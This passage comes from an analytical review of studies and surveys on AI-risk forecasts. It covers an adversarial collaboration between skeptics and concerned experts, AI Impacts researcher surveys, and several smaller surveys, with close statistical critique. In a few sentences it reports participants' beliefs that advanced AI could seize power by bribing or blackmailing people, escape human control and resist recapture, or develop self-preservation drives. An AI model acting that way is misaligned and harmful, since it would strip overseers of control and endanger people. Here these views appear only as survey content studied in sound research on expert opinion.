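The researchers did not ask participants whether the other side had understood them, although some volunteered that it hadn't. Seven of the eleven skeptics said they were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three were dissatisfied.

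Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in the body of the report and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the results make it hard to believe that the skeptics had never encountered the arguments for AI risk but don't rule out subtler misunderstandings.

### Powerful AI by 2100, then a gap of four centuries

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also surveyed everyone about the longer-run effects of AI. They defined "powerful AI" as AI that outperforms humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that it would exist by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045, and the skeptics gave 2450.

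The near-identical forecasts of powerful AI help to locate the disagreement about catastrophe. Suppose, for simplicity, that AI can cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 only if powerful AI exists by then. Dividing each group's final forecast of catastrophe by its forecast of powerful AI gives a rough probability of catastrophe supposing that powerful AI arrives:

Skeptics: 0.12% ÷ 90% ≈ 0.13%

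Concerned: 20% ÷ 88% ≈ 22.7%

If the skeptics adopted the concerned group's 88% chance of powerful AI, their forecast of catastrophe would stay at about 0.12%. It would rise to about 20.5% if they instead kept their own 90% and adopted the concerned group's 22.7% chance of catastrophe given powerful AI. Almost all of the gap therefore comes from what the groups expect to happen once powerful AI exists. These groups resemble Ada and Cara even more closely than the tournament groups did. Dividing medians is a rough method, but no plausible correction would let a two-point difference over powerful AI explain a 20-point gap over catastrophe.

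The shared deadline could still conceal a disagreement about timelines. Two people can both give powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, even if one expects it in 2035 and the other in 2095. The first would then be allowing 65 years for a catastrophe to happen, and the second only five. Different timelines probably explain only a small part of the 405-year gap in the dates for displacement, because the skeptics came from the tournament, where the median superforecaster expected advanced AI by 2060, only 14 years later than the median AI expert.

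The skeptics' median date of 2450 could easily have been different, because three of the eleven answered "never" and, with so few people, the median depends on whoever is in the middle. The question was also open to interpretation. The researchers asked when AI's power over people would at least match the power that people held over other animals and plants in 2023. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study wondered whether this would include people deferring to AI advisers that really served their interests, or people gradually turning themselves into AIs. Some participants said that displacement would not necessarily be bad. Still, 2045 and 2450 are different forecasts under any reading of the question.

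To understand why the skeptics thought AI that could do nearly all cognitive work would take centuries to become the dominant force, the researchers read their written reasoning and interviewed three of them. Some skeptics expected a "long tail" of important tasks that would still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars. They thought an AI that was better than humans in 95% of domains might still depend on them for the rest. Others pointed to Moravec's paradox, the observation that physical skills are often harder for machines than abstract reasoning. They thought that without capable robots, AI would have difficulty taking control of resources in the physical world.

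Skeptics also expected slow adoption, because companies take time to build new technology into their work and people remain attached to the old. They thought powerful AI might even exist without being widely used, because it cost too much or because governments and companies decided against it. The median skeptic gave this outcome a 20.4% chance by 2100, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

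People on both sides had doubts about scaling. Some skeptics thought AI would run short of useful training data or would need new conceptual breakthroughs. Two said they would change their views on AI progress if systems could learn from sensory data in roughly the way people do. One concerned participant also doubted that more computing power alone would take existing models to superintelligence, but thought that clever combinations of existing methods, with enough computing power, would do it. The researchers did not count how many people on each side held these views, so the study cannot show how closely beliefs about scaling were correlated with beliefs about risk.

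Concerned participants replied that AI would soon speed up its own development. Human-level systems would work faster and more cheaply than human researchers, which might quickly lead to far more capable systems. They also argued that AI would not need robots, because it could act through computers or by bribing and blackmailing people.

The groups also disagreed about what goals an advanced AI would have. Concerned participants thought it would probably acquire goals that endangered humanity, even if it was not hostile to people. It might see them as a threat, or use up the resources they needed to live. Some also feared that an AI trained to pursue a safe goal might pursue a different one in unfamiliar situations. Skeptics answered that AI could have a vast range of goals, few of which would require anyone's death, and that systems trained on human data would probably absorb human values.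 One skeptic put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and suspected that a few other skeptics would think this high.

### Which disasters, and when

The survey also covered different ways AI might do harm. The groups disagreed most about disasters that AI would cause by itself.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes human extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
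| AI unintentionally causes human extinction | 0.01% | 3% |
| People use AI to cause human extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| Human misuse of AI causes a large fall in well-being | 4% | 2% |

The concerned group's probability that AI would intentionally cause extinction was 600 times the skeptics', but their probability of extinction was only about 17 times as high when people were to blame. The skeptics were more pessimistic than the concerned group about misuse that made life much worse without ending it. They therefore seem to have doubted specifically that AI would act against humanity by itself within this century, rather than being optimistic about technology in general.

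The researchers then combined several bad outcomes and asked about the next thousand years. These outcomes included extinction through AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| At least one of these outcomes | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
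| None by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude from the bottom row that the skeptics saw a 30% chance of a bad outcome and the concerned group a 40% chance. They take this as substantial evidence that the two groups disagree less when they consider longer periods and a wider range of harms. The concerned group placed most of the risk before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over centuries.

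The 30% and 40% figures overstate how closely the groups agree. The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to 39.6%, almost ten points more than the 30% implied by the bottom row. Medians need not add up, but this gap is about as large as the difference between the groups. The groups' answers also overlap less than the totals suggest, because at least three-quarters of the concerned participants gave humanity a lower chance of avoiding all these outcomes than the median skeptic did.

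The groups also had different disasters in mind, at least for this century. The skeptics mostly imagined ones that humanity would survive, while the concerned group gave extinction much more weight. The skeptics' medians for the three kinds of extinction add up to 0.06%, less than a hundredth of their 7.6% for all the bad outcomes before 2100. The concerned group's add up to 15.5%, more than two-fifths of their 35%. Adding medians is crude, but the difference is large enough that some error would not change the conclusion.

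If humanity reaches 2100 without any of these outcomes, the concerned group's figures imply a risk of only about 6% to 8% for the rest of the thousand years, depending on which rows of the table one uses. The skeptics' figures imply about 24% to 35%, so they would then be the more worried group if both kept to their forecasts. Perhaps the concerned participants thought that a civilisation that had survived the arrival of superhuman AI would be fairly safe from it, whereas many skeptics thought superhuman AI would not have arrived by then.

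Many participants said their own long-range figures were highly uncertain. The figures are still useful for showing what people believed in 2023, since a skeptic who gives 0.1% for 2100 may still think the outcome could happen later.

### Slow change or a new species

Rosenberg and colleagues also came to think, from the way people argued, that the groups disagreed about something deeper than AI. Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which made human extinction within a few decades seem very unlikely. Concerned participants more often started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents as humans spread across the world. If the arrival of a more intelligent species is often fatal to less intelligent ones, then anyone who expects humanity to survive alongside much smarter machines has to explain why.

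Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust an argument with several logical steps, even if nobody had yet observed the danger it described. Skeptics tended to think that such arguments usually turn out to be wrong because the world is complicated, and wanted to see real systems behaving dangerously.

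One concerned participant described a related difference as "default-success" versus "default-failure". Skeptics listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities, while concerned participants did the same with the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. If extinction requires four independent failures, each with a 30% chance, its probability is 0.8%. If survival requires three independent successes, each with an 80% chance, the probability of extinction is 49%. Either set of figures could seem moderate to the person who chose it. Both calculations assume that the steps are independent, which is doubtful. An AI that can escape human control, for example, is probably better than most at resisting attempts to regain it, so treating these steps as independent would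 make extinction look too unlikely. Similarly, a society that does one thing right may be more likely to do the next thing right, and ignoring this would make survival look too unlikely.

This account of the two worldviews is plausible, but the researchers drew it from forum posts, calls and survey comments rather than measuring it as they measured the forecasts. They say a detailed analysis was beyond the project's scope. Nobody scored how much each participant trusted theoretical arguments, or checked whether the same people would divide the same way over a subject other than AI.

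The conditional forecasts came closest to a measurement. In them, each group expected to learn more if people it already trusted changed their minds than if the other side's experts did. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as evidence that the disagreement extends beyond facts about AI, because people who differed only over such facts should change their minds when they learn new ones. But, as they note, the debate supplied few new facts about what AI would do, so people who disagreed only about facts could also have finished the eight weeks with much the same views.

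The researchers also did not test the long-run factual questions that might have closed the gap. All the conditional forecasts concerned events by 2030, except for one about economic growth by 2070. Nobody asked the skeptics to forecast the risk of catastrophe on the assumption that AI had displaced humans by 2060. An answer of 20% would have shown that much of the apparent clash of worldviews was a disagreement about how quickly AI gains power, while an answer of 0.5% would have made the case for a deeper difference much stronger.

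The researchers also warn against treating the groups as two schools of thought. People on the same side often disagreed about which events would matter, and even about whether a given event would be good or bad news. The researchers thought they had probably measured many sets of beliefs about AI risk rather than two.

The researchers do not claim to know why the two groups reasoned differently, but suggest professional training, personality and social incentives as possible reasons. The skeptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and communicated faster by email, which might mean they were more conscientious. But nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were domain experts. Any habit more common among superforecasters would probably also have been more common among the skeptics, whether or not it was related to their views on AI.

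## Surveys of published AI researchers: timelines, question wording and risk

The tournament and the adversarial collaboration included too few AI researchers to show how beliefs vary together across the field. Surveys of published researchers cover thousands of them and include questions about both timelines and risk. They also show how much a forecast can depend on a question's wording, which limits what any survey can show about clustering.

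### From 170 respondents to thousands

In 1972, Michie polled the participants in a London lecture series, and most thought human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019).

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 people about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). Their questionnaire, reproduced in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), defined this as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. But Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that only 29 of the 170 were leading AI experts, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. The AGI researchers were the most likely to reply and gave the earliest dates.

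Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has instead surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first of these surveys. Grace's team defines HLMI more strictly, as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also ask when machines will be able to take over every occupation. The last column below gives respondents' median probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

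| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance for all occupations | Extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

AI Impacts released the fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. By then the answers were more than 18 months old, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio noted in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

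Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years closer, but the median probability of extinction stayed at 5% and the average probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome fell from 14% to 9%. If shorter timelines made researchers more worried, these estimates should have risen, other things being equal. In the next survey, the HLMI date moved another five years closer and the median probability of extinction doubled to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when few people have changed their minds.

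Researchers as a group came to expect HLMI much sooner, but their expectations of what would happen before and after it changed little. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI. Forecasts for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023. Each survey had a different sample, so these averages cannot show whether the individuals who shortened their timelines also became more worried.

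### How three answers become a curve

Grace's team asks half of the respondents for the years in which HLMI will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half for the probability that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each respondent therefore supplies three pairs of a year and a probability rather than a full timeline.

The team then fits a smooth curve to each person's three pairs. They use a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, and choose the curve that makes this sum as small as possible:

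Σ (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))²

Here pᵢ is the probability the person gave for year tᵢ, and F(tᵢ) is the curve's value for that year. Finally, they average everyone's curves year by year. The published date is the year this average reaches 50%.

A curve with two parameters usually cannot pass through three points, so fitting one to a respondent's three answers can change them. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. Using curves that matched every answer exactly barely changed the overall average.

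The averaging matters more. Suppose one person gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives it 10%. The average is 50%, so the published date for a 50% chance would be 2040, even though neither person thinks the chance by then is 50%. Adamczewski preferred medians, and combined the questions about tasks and occupations. The resulting median forecast was 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. For 2048, a quarter of the individual curves were below 1% and another quarter were above 60%.

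The average curve for occupations is also very flat in its upper half, taking more than 700 years to climb from 50% to 80% in his reconstruction of the 2023 results. A moderate change of opinion can therefore move the published date by decades, which may explain some of its large swings between surveys.

### Years or probabilities, tasks or occupations

The median answers from 2023, before any curve-fitting, show how much the wording mattered.

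| Question | HLMI (all tasks) | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents asked to name the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving gave a date 20 years away. Those asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years said 30%, and they reached 50% only at 40 years. After curve-fitting, the two groups' 50% dates were 17 and 34 years away. Respondents were randomly assigned to the two versions, so the wording must have caused nearly all of this difference. Nobody knows which version gives better forecasts.

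Respondents put the automation of all occupations 69 years later than HLMI in the 2023 survey and 56 years later in the 2024 survey. This gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people should be able to do every job. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question came after others about specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have made people think of physical work. Some respondents may also have imagined employers replacing everyone, although both questions included an instruction to consider only what would be feasible.

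Articles that give a date from the survey mostly give only the earlier one, for HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

Wording can also make researchers appear split into two camps. When Adamczewski plotted the forecasts for automating all occupations by 2080 or 2100, he found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, and called opinion "extremely polarised". But he had combined people who answered in years with people who answered in probabilities. Half of the first group expected a 50% chance of full automation within 70 years, while half of the second group gave it a 10% chance or less within 50 years. Some of the polarisation may therefore come from the questionnaire, and he accepts that sensitivity to wording explains part of the spread. The HLMI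 forecasts did not form two strong clusters.

Estimates of risk also vary with question wording. In 2023, 1,321 people gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, and their median was 5%. Another 661 people gave a probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause that outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. A third version, limited to the next 100 years, had a median of 5% among 655 people.

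### What noise does to a correlation

If answers depend partly on how someone happened to read the question that day, beliefs will seem less closely linked than they are. Statisticians call this attenuation. The reliability of a question is the share of the variation in its answers that reflects real differences between people, as opposed to noise. If the noise in one answer is unrelated to the noise in the other, and to what people really believe, then

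observed r = true r × √(reliability of the first answer × reliability of the second)

Suppose the true correlation between timelines and risk is 0.6, and the two questions have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7. The observed correlation will be 0.6 × √0.35, or about 0.35. A reader who didn't correct for reliability would think that timelines account for about 13% of the variation in views on risk, when the true figure is 36%.

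A wording effect does not always weaken the correlation between timelines and risk. If asking for probabilities doubled everyone's timeline, the people who saw that version would still be in the same order, and their timelines would correlate with risk just as strongly. Mixing the two versions would weaken the correlation, by about 6% as a rough calculation from Adamczewski's figures suggests. The same calculation suggests that mixing questions about tasks with questions about occupations would weaken it by about 15%. An analyst can avoid both losses by studying each version separately.

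Noise is harder to remove when it comes from respondents interpreting the same words differently. Those who take "feasible" to mean "in common use" will give later dates even if they agree with other respondents about the technology. Noise can also inflate a correlation when it affects both answers in the same way. A respondent who imagines an unusually powerful machine throughout the survey may give both a later date and a higher risk, which would make longer timelines seem to be associated with greater concern about risk.

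Nobody has published reliabilities for these questions. The closest evidence on timelines is in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reports a 2019 re-survey of a small group of respondents from the 2016 survey. The group's date for an even chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant. A group's average can stay the same while its members' answers move in opposite directions, so this is little evidence of how consistent individuals are. Some answers in 2023 were plainly mistaken. For example, 196 people gave an event a lower probability of having happened by a later deadline than by an earlier one, and the team removed those answers.

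The reliability of answers about risk would be easier to check because, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, everyone who completed the survey answered two different questions about outcomes like extinction. The correlation between the two answers across respondents would give a rough measure of reliability.

### Region, seniority and prior thought

These are the comparisons between groups of respondents that Grace's team published from the 2023 survey. A dash means that the survey's demographic appendix gives no comparison.

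| Comparison | Date for HLMI | Median chance of extinction or similar | Median chance of an extremely good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in Asia, against elsewhere | 11 years earlier | 10% against 5% (North America and Europe) | 15% against 10% |
| Industry against academia | – | 5% in both | 12.75% against 10% |
| More prior thought against less | – | 9% against 5% | 15% against 10% |
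| Years in the field | No significant effect | – | – |
| Number of citations | No significant effect | – | – |

The HLMI question had 1,714 respondents in all, and the question about good and bad outcomes had 2,704.

Only the regional comparison covers both timelines and risk. Researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI sooner and gave a higher probability of extinction, which fits the familiar picture of two camps, but they were also more hopeful about HLMI's overall effects. These are differences between groups, so the pattern may not hold among individuals within either region.

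One of the comparisons between respondents who had thought more and less about the topic is probably wrong. Of the 1,113 people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, 71% reportedly gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought about it "a little" or "very little". But the first group's median for that outcome was 5%, which is impossible if 71% of them were above 10%.

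In the same comparison, only 41% of the first group reportedly gave an extremely good outcome more than a 10% chance, which contradicts their median of 15%. Swapping the 71% and the 41% would remove both contradictions. An average of about 38% across the two groups would then have given an extremely bad outcome that chance, which matches the full sample if "more than 10%" should read "at least 10%". If the two figures were indeed swapped, the difference between people who had thought more and less about the subject was 7 percentage points, not 37. The difference on the direct question about extinction was also fairly small.

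### Hope and fear in the same people

The 2023 survey also asked respondents to assume HLMI would exist and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of those, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

About a third of all respondents, or nearly 900 people, were optimists overall but still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. They made up most of the respondents who gave it that high a chance. In the adversarial collaboration, no skeptic finished above 2%, so these optimists might have looked like concerned participants there. However, that study asked about catastrophe by 2100 and did not tell people to assume that HLMI would exist.

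Respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad were still less likely than others to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the others, the share who did so works out at about 78%. Some link was inevitable, because each person's probabilities had to add up to 100% and more weight on good outcomes left less for bad ones. Even so, 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave an extremely good one at least a 5% chance. AI Impacts concluded that there were few confident optimists or pessimists.

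Researchers did not split into clear groups on policy either. In the 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, 51% of researchers gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Only 34% said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and another 34% chose faster progress. If these figures describe the same population, at least a sixth of researchers saw a risk of 10% or more but did not choose slower progress.

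### The missing correlation

Nobody appears to have published the correlation between these researchers' timelines and their estimates of risk. It should be possible to calculate it for 2023, because the full anonymised answers are public, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Of the 2,778 respondents, 1,714 gave usable HLMI forecasts and 2,704 answered the question about outcomes, so at least 1,640 must have done both. With that many people, even a correlation of 0.1 would be clearly distinguishable from zero.

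An analyst should compare the rank order of people's dates instead of the dates themselves, because the team recorded "never" as 100 million years. People answered the question about outcomes assuming that HLMI would exist, so a correlation would show whether those who expect it sooner also expect it to go worse. It would miss anyone whose low estimate of extinction comes mainly from doubting that HLMI will arrive. Answers to the direct questions about extinction reflect those doubts, but each person saw only one version, so there are fewer people to compare.

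Randomly assigning questions keeps the groups comparable, but it limits which beliefs researchers can compare within the same person. Only about 300 people answered each question about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own progress. If the team assigned questions independently, about 140 of those 300 also answered the most common extinction question, too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.1 from zero. Surveys designed to compare many beliefs avoid this problem by asking everyone the same questions.

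Non-response is harder to deal with. About 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, and 10% in 2024. In 2023 the team paid respondents $50 and kept the invitation vague so that people's views would not affect whether they replied. They found no sign of response bias large enough to change the results much. But they could not know what the other 85% thought about extinction, and people who consider the subject silly may have closed the survey when they reached it. Sarma and colleagues worry that surveys like these may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about what AI can achieve.

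Either bias could change the averages without much affecting the correlation. The correlation would be too high if people with moderate views were the least likely to reply, and too low if people at one end of the range were missing. The 2024 survey may have the second problem. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the team draws its sample.

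## Surveys that ask about scaling, AGI and risk together

A few surveys have asked each respondent about several subjects that divide AI forecasters. They are older, smaller or vaguer than the AI Impacts surveys, but they are the best published evidence on whether beliefs about scaling, AGI and risk are correlated.

### Language researchers in 2022

In May and June 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed natural language processing (NLP) researchers for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). Of the 480 people who finished the survey, they analysed the 327 who had recently co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of everyone who met that condition. Americans were overrepresented, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey through Twitter.

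Respondents agreed or disagreed with 32 statements. These are the ones closest to the beliefs at issue, in shortened form.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% |
| Recent large models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% |
| AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% |
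| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% |

Respondents also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree. Their average guess for the first statement was 47%, nearly three times the true figure, and the largest error in the survey. Their guesses about AGI were roughly right. Michael and colleagues suspect that public discussion of large models gave a false impression of what the field believed.

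Many respondents believed in progress towards AGI without believing in scaling. Since 57% saw progress towards AGI and only 17% thought scaling would be enough, at least 40% must have held the first belief without the second. (This is approximate, because the percentages leave out people who took no side.) The scaling statement was strong, though, and a milder version would have attracted more support.

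Michael and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between every pair of answers. People who thought a model trained only on text could understand language were more likely to see progress towards AGI (a correlation of 0.42) and to believe in scaling (0.30). They were less likely to think the field focused too much on scale (−0.35). Michael and colleagues call this set of views "LM optimist", after language models, and the opposite set "LM pessimist", but warn that individuals do not divide cleanly between the two.

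The link between scaling and catastrophe was weaker. Michael and colleagues list the 20 strongest correlations between statements from different parts of the questionnaire, and none involves catastrophe. The weakest on the list is 0.28, so the correlation between scaling and catastrophe can't have been stronger than that, whether positive or negative. The same limit applies to scaling and progress towards AGI, which people often treat as almost the same belief. Noise in the answers or the small number of people who agreed with the scaling statement may have hidden a closer link.

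Questions about progress towards AGI, economic transformation and catastrophe appeared in the same part of the questionnaire, and the answers to all three correlated positively with one another. But people could reach the same answer about catastrophe for different reasons. Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) were more likely than respondents overall to find catastrophe plausible. Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups may doubt society's ability to manage powerful technology because technology already harms them. This concern differs from the fear that a superintelligent machine will escape control, and it doesn't require any particular view of scaling.

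They also used principal component analysis, which finds combinations of answers that vary together. The strongest combination was enthusiasm for large models. Concern about AGI and fast progress formed a second. The five strongest features of a third included belief in catastrophe and the views that most NLP research is of dubious value and that NLP will not do good in future. In this sample, therefore, belief in catastrophe went partly with pessimism about the field, rather than with confidence that its methods would soon produce AGI.

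### Field's two views

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* while on an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. He emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers on his fellowship, who made up most of the safety researchers in the sample.

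Respondents rated how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four short passages, and rated the statements again. Field drew the statements from 42 interviews with AI researchers, using the language model Claude to pick out common objections to worrying about AI. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

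| Statement, shortened | Field's grouping | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | Tool | 37% |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | Tool | 43% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | Tool | 35% |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | Agent | 51% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Agent | 77% |
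| AGI is too far away to worry about | – | 42% |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | – | 27% |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare that matters morally | – | 57% |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | – | 17% |

Field drew a diagram linking any two beliefs whose correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. It included the five statements with the strongest correlations and a question about when to build AGI. He identified two views from the diagram, "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". He did not sort the respondents into groups or say how many held either set of beliefs.

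Some people held parts of both views. If the same people answered each question, at least 20% agreed both that people overstate catastrophic risks and that researchers should be concerned about them. These two statements are supposed to mark opposite views, but someone can consistently think a danger is exaggerated and still want experts to work on it. The belief that AIs might deserve moral consideration, which 57% held, did not clearly belong to either view because it had little correlation with the other beliefs.

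Field asked when people thought we *should* build AGI, not when they expected it, and the answers ranged from "never" to "as fast as possible". These preferences correlated strongly with views on risk, since people who think a technology is dangerous usually want it later. This finding is compatible with the familiar picture of two camps, in which the worried people have short timelines, because a person can expect AGI soon and still want it to be built later.

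Field came closest to asking when respondents expected AGI by asking whether they agreed that it is too far away to worry about. He says agreement with this statement correlated highly with other beliefs. However, the statement combines a forecast with a judgement about priorities. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 might disagree because they think preparation will take 50 years, while someone who expects it in 2035 might disagree because it's so close.

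The statement about existing methods is the closest to a question about scaling, and it belongs to neither view. Safety researchers were the most confident that existing methods could produce AGI, averaging 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. They were also the most worried about catastrophe. This fits the popular picture that the two beliefs go together, but it compares group averages, not individuals. The group of safety researchers was also tiny. Their averages for all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, after rounding, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

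### Does reading about safety make people worry?

People who knew less about AI safety were less concerned. For example, 41% of those unfamiliar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the term fairly well. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field concludes that some skepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

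He concludes that the relationship is strong, but a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in views. The direction of causation is also unclear, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about AI safety.

Recruitment could also have produced much of the correlation. Field found most of his safety researchers through a fellowship for people working on AI safety, so they were bound to know the terms and likely to be worried. Their average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks was 1.57 on the five-point scale, compared with about 3.3 for academics and industry professionals. Suppose seven of 86 respondents were safety researchers who averaged 3.5 on the familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, and everyone else averaged 1.1, with an overall standard deviation of about 1.4. The difference between the groups would then produce a correlation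 of about −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference within either group.

The familiarity scores in that calculation are guesses chosen to roughly match the published percentages. The correlation among academics alone would be a better test because it would exclude the safety researchers, but Field reports the correlation only for the whole sample.

Many respondents seem to have accepted the idea of instrumental convergence without being familiar with the term. In the survey, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, yet 51% agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation, which is one of the idea's main predictions. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of the term, but that is actually the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

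Field tested more directly whether reading changes minds by assigning participants at random to one of four passages, three of which warned about the dangers of advanced technology. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so it could have missed a modest effect. The adversarial collaboration is stronger evidence against the idea that skeptics are unconvinced because they haven't read enough, since its skeptics spent weeks on the arguments and barely changed their views.

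### Two larger surveys

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. About 67% were academics and 53% were in North America. Of the respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

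The 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which subjects to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 36% answered those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. People who chose the AGI questions may also have had stronger views about AGI than those who skipped them. Still, the doubts about scaling are consistent with the answers on reasoning, where 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic.

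AAAI summarises the answers subject by subject, so its results don't show whether people who doubt scaling are also more likely to be cautious about AGI. About three-quarters of respondents expressed each view. Even if the same people answered both questions, the share who gave both majority answers could be anywhere from 53% to 76%, and it would be about 59% if the answers were unrelated. The correlation could therefore be anything from about −0.3 to nearly 1.

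In the second, much larger survey, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) emailed nearly 100,000 AI preprint authors in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked whether AGI was inevitable, without defining AGI, and 51% agreed and 24% disagreed. They also asked respondents what one thing about AI worried them most, and coded the written answers by subject.

Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment as a worry (5% compared with 1%), and less likely to name hype (2% compared with 10%). O'Donovan and colleagues also found that they were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and Tech Brew (2025) reports that they were more likely to see greater benefits than risks overall. Belief that AGI is inevitable therefore went with both more fear of extinction and more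 support for fast development, though not necessarily in the same people, since about 95% of those who held this belief named some other worry.

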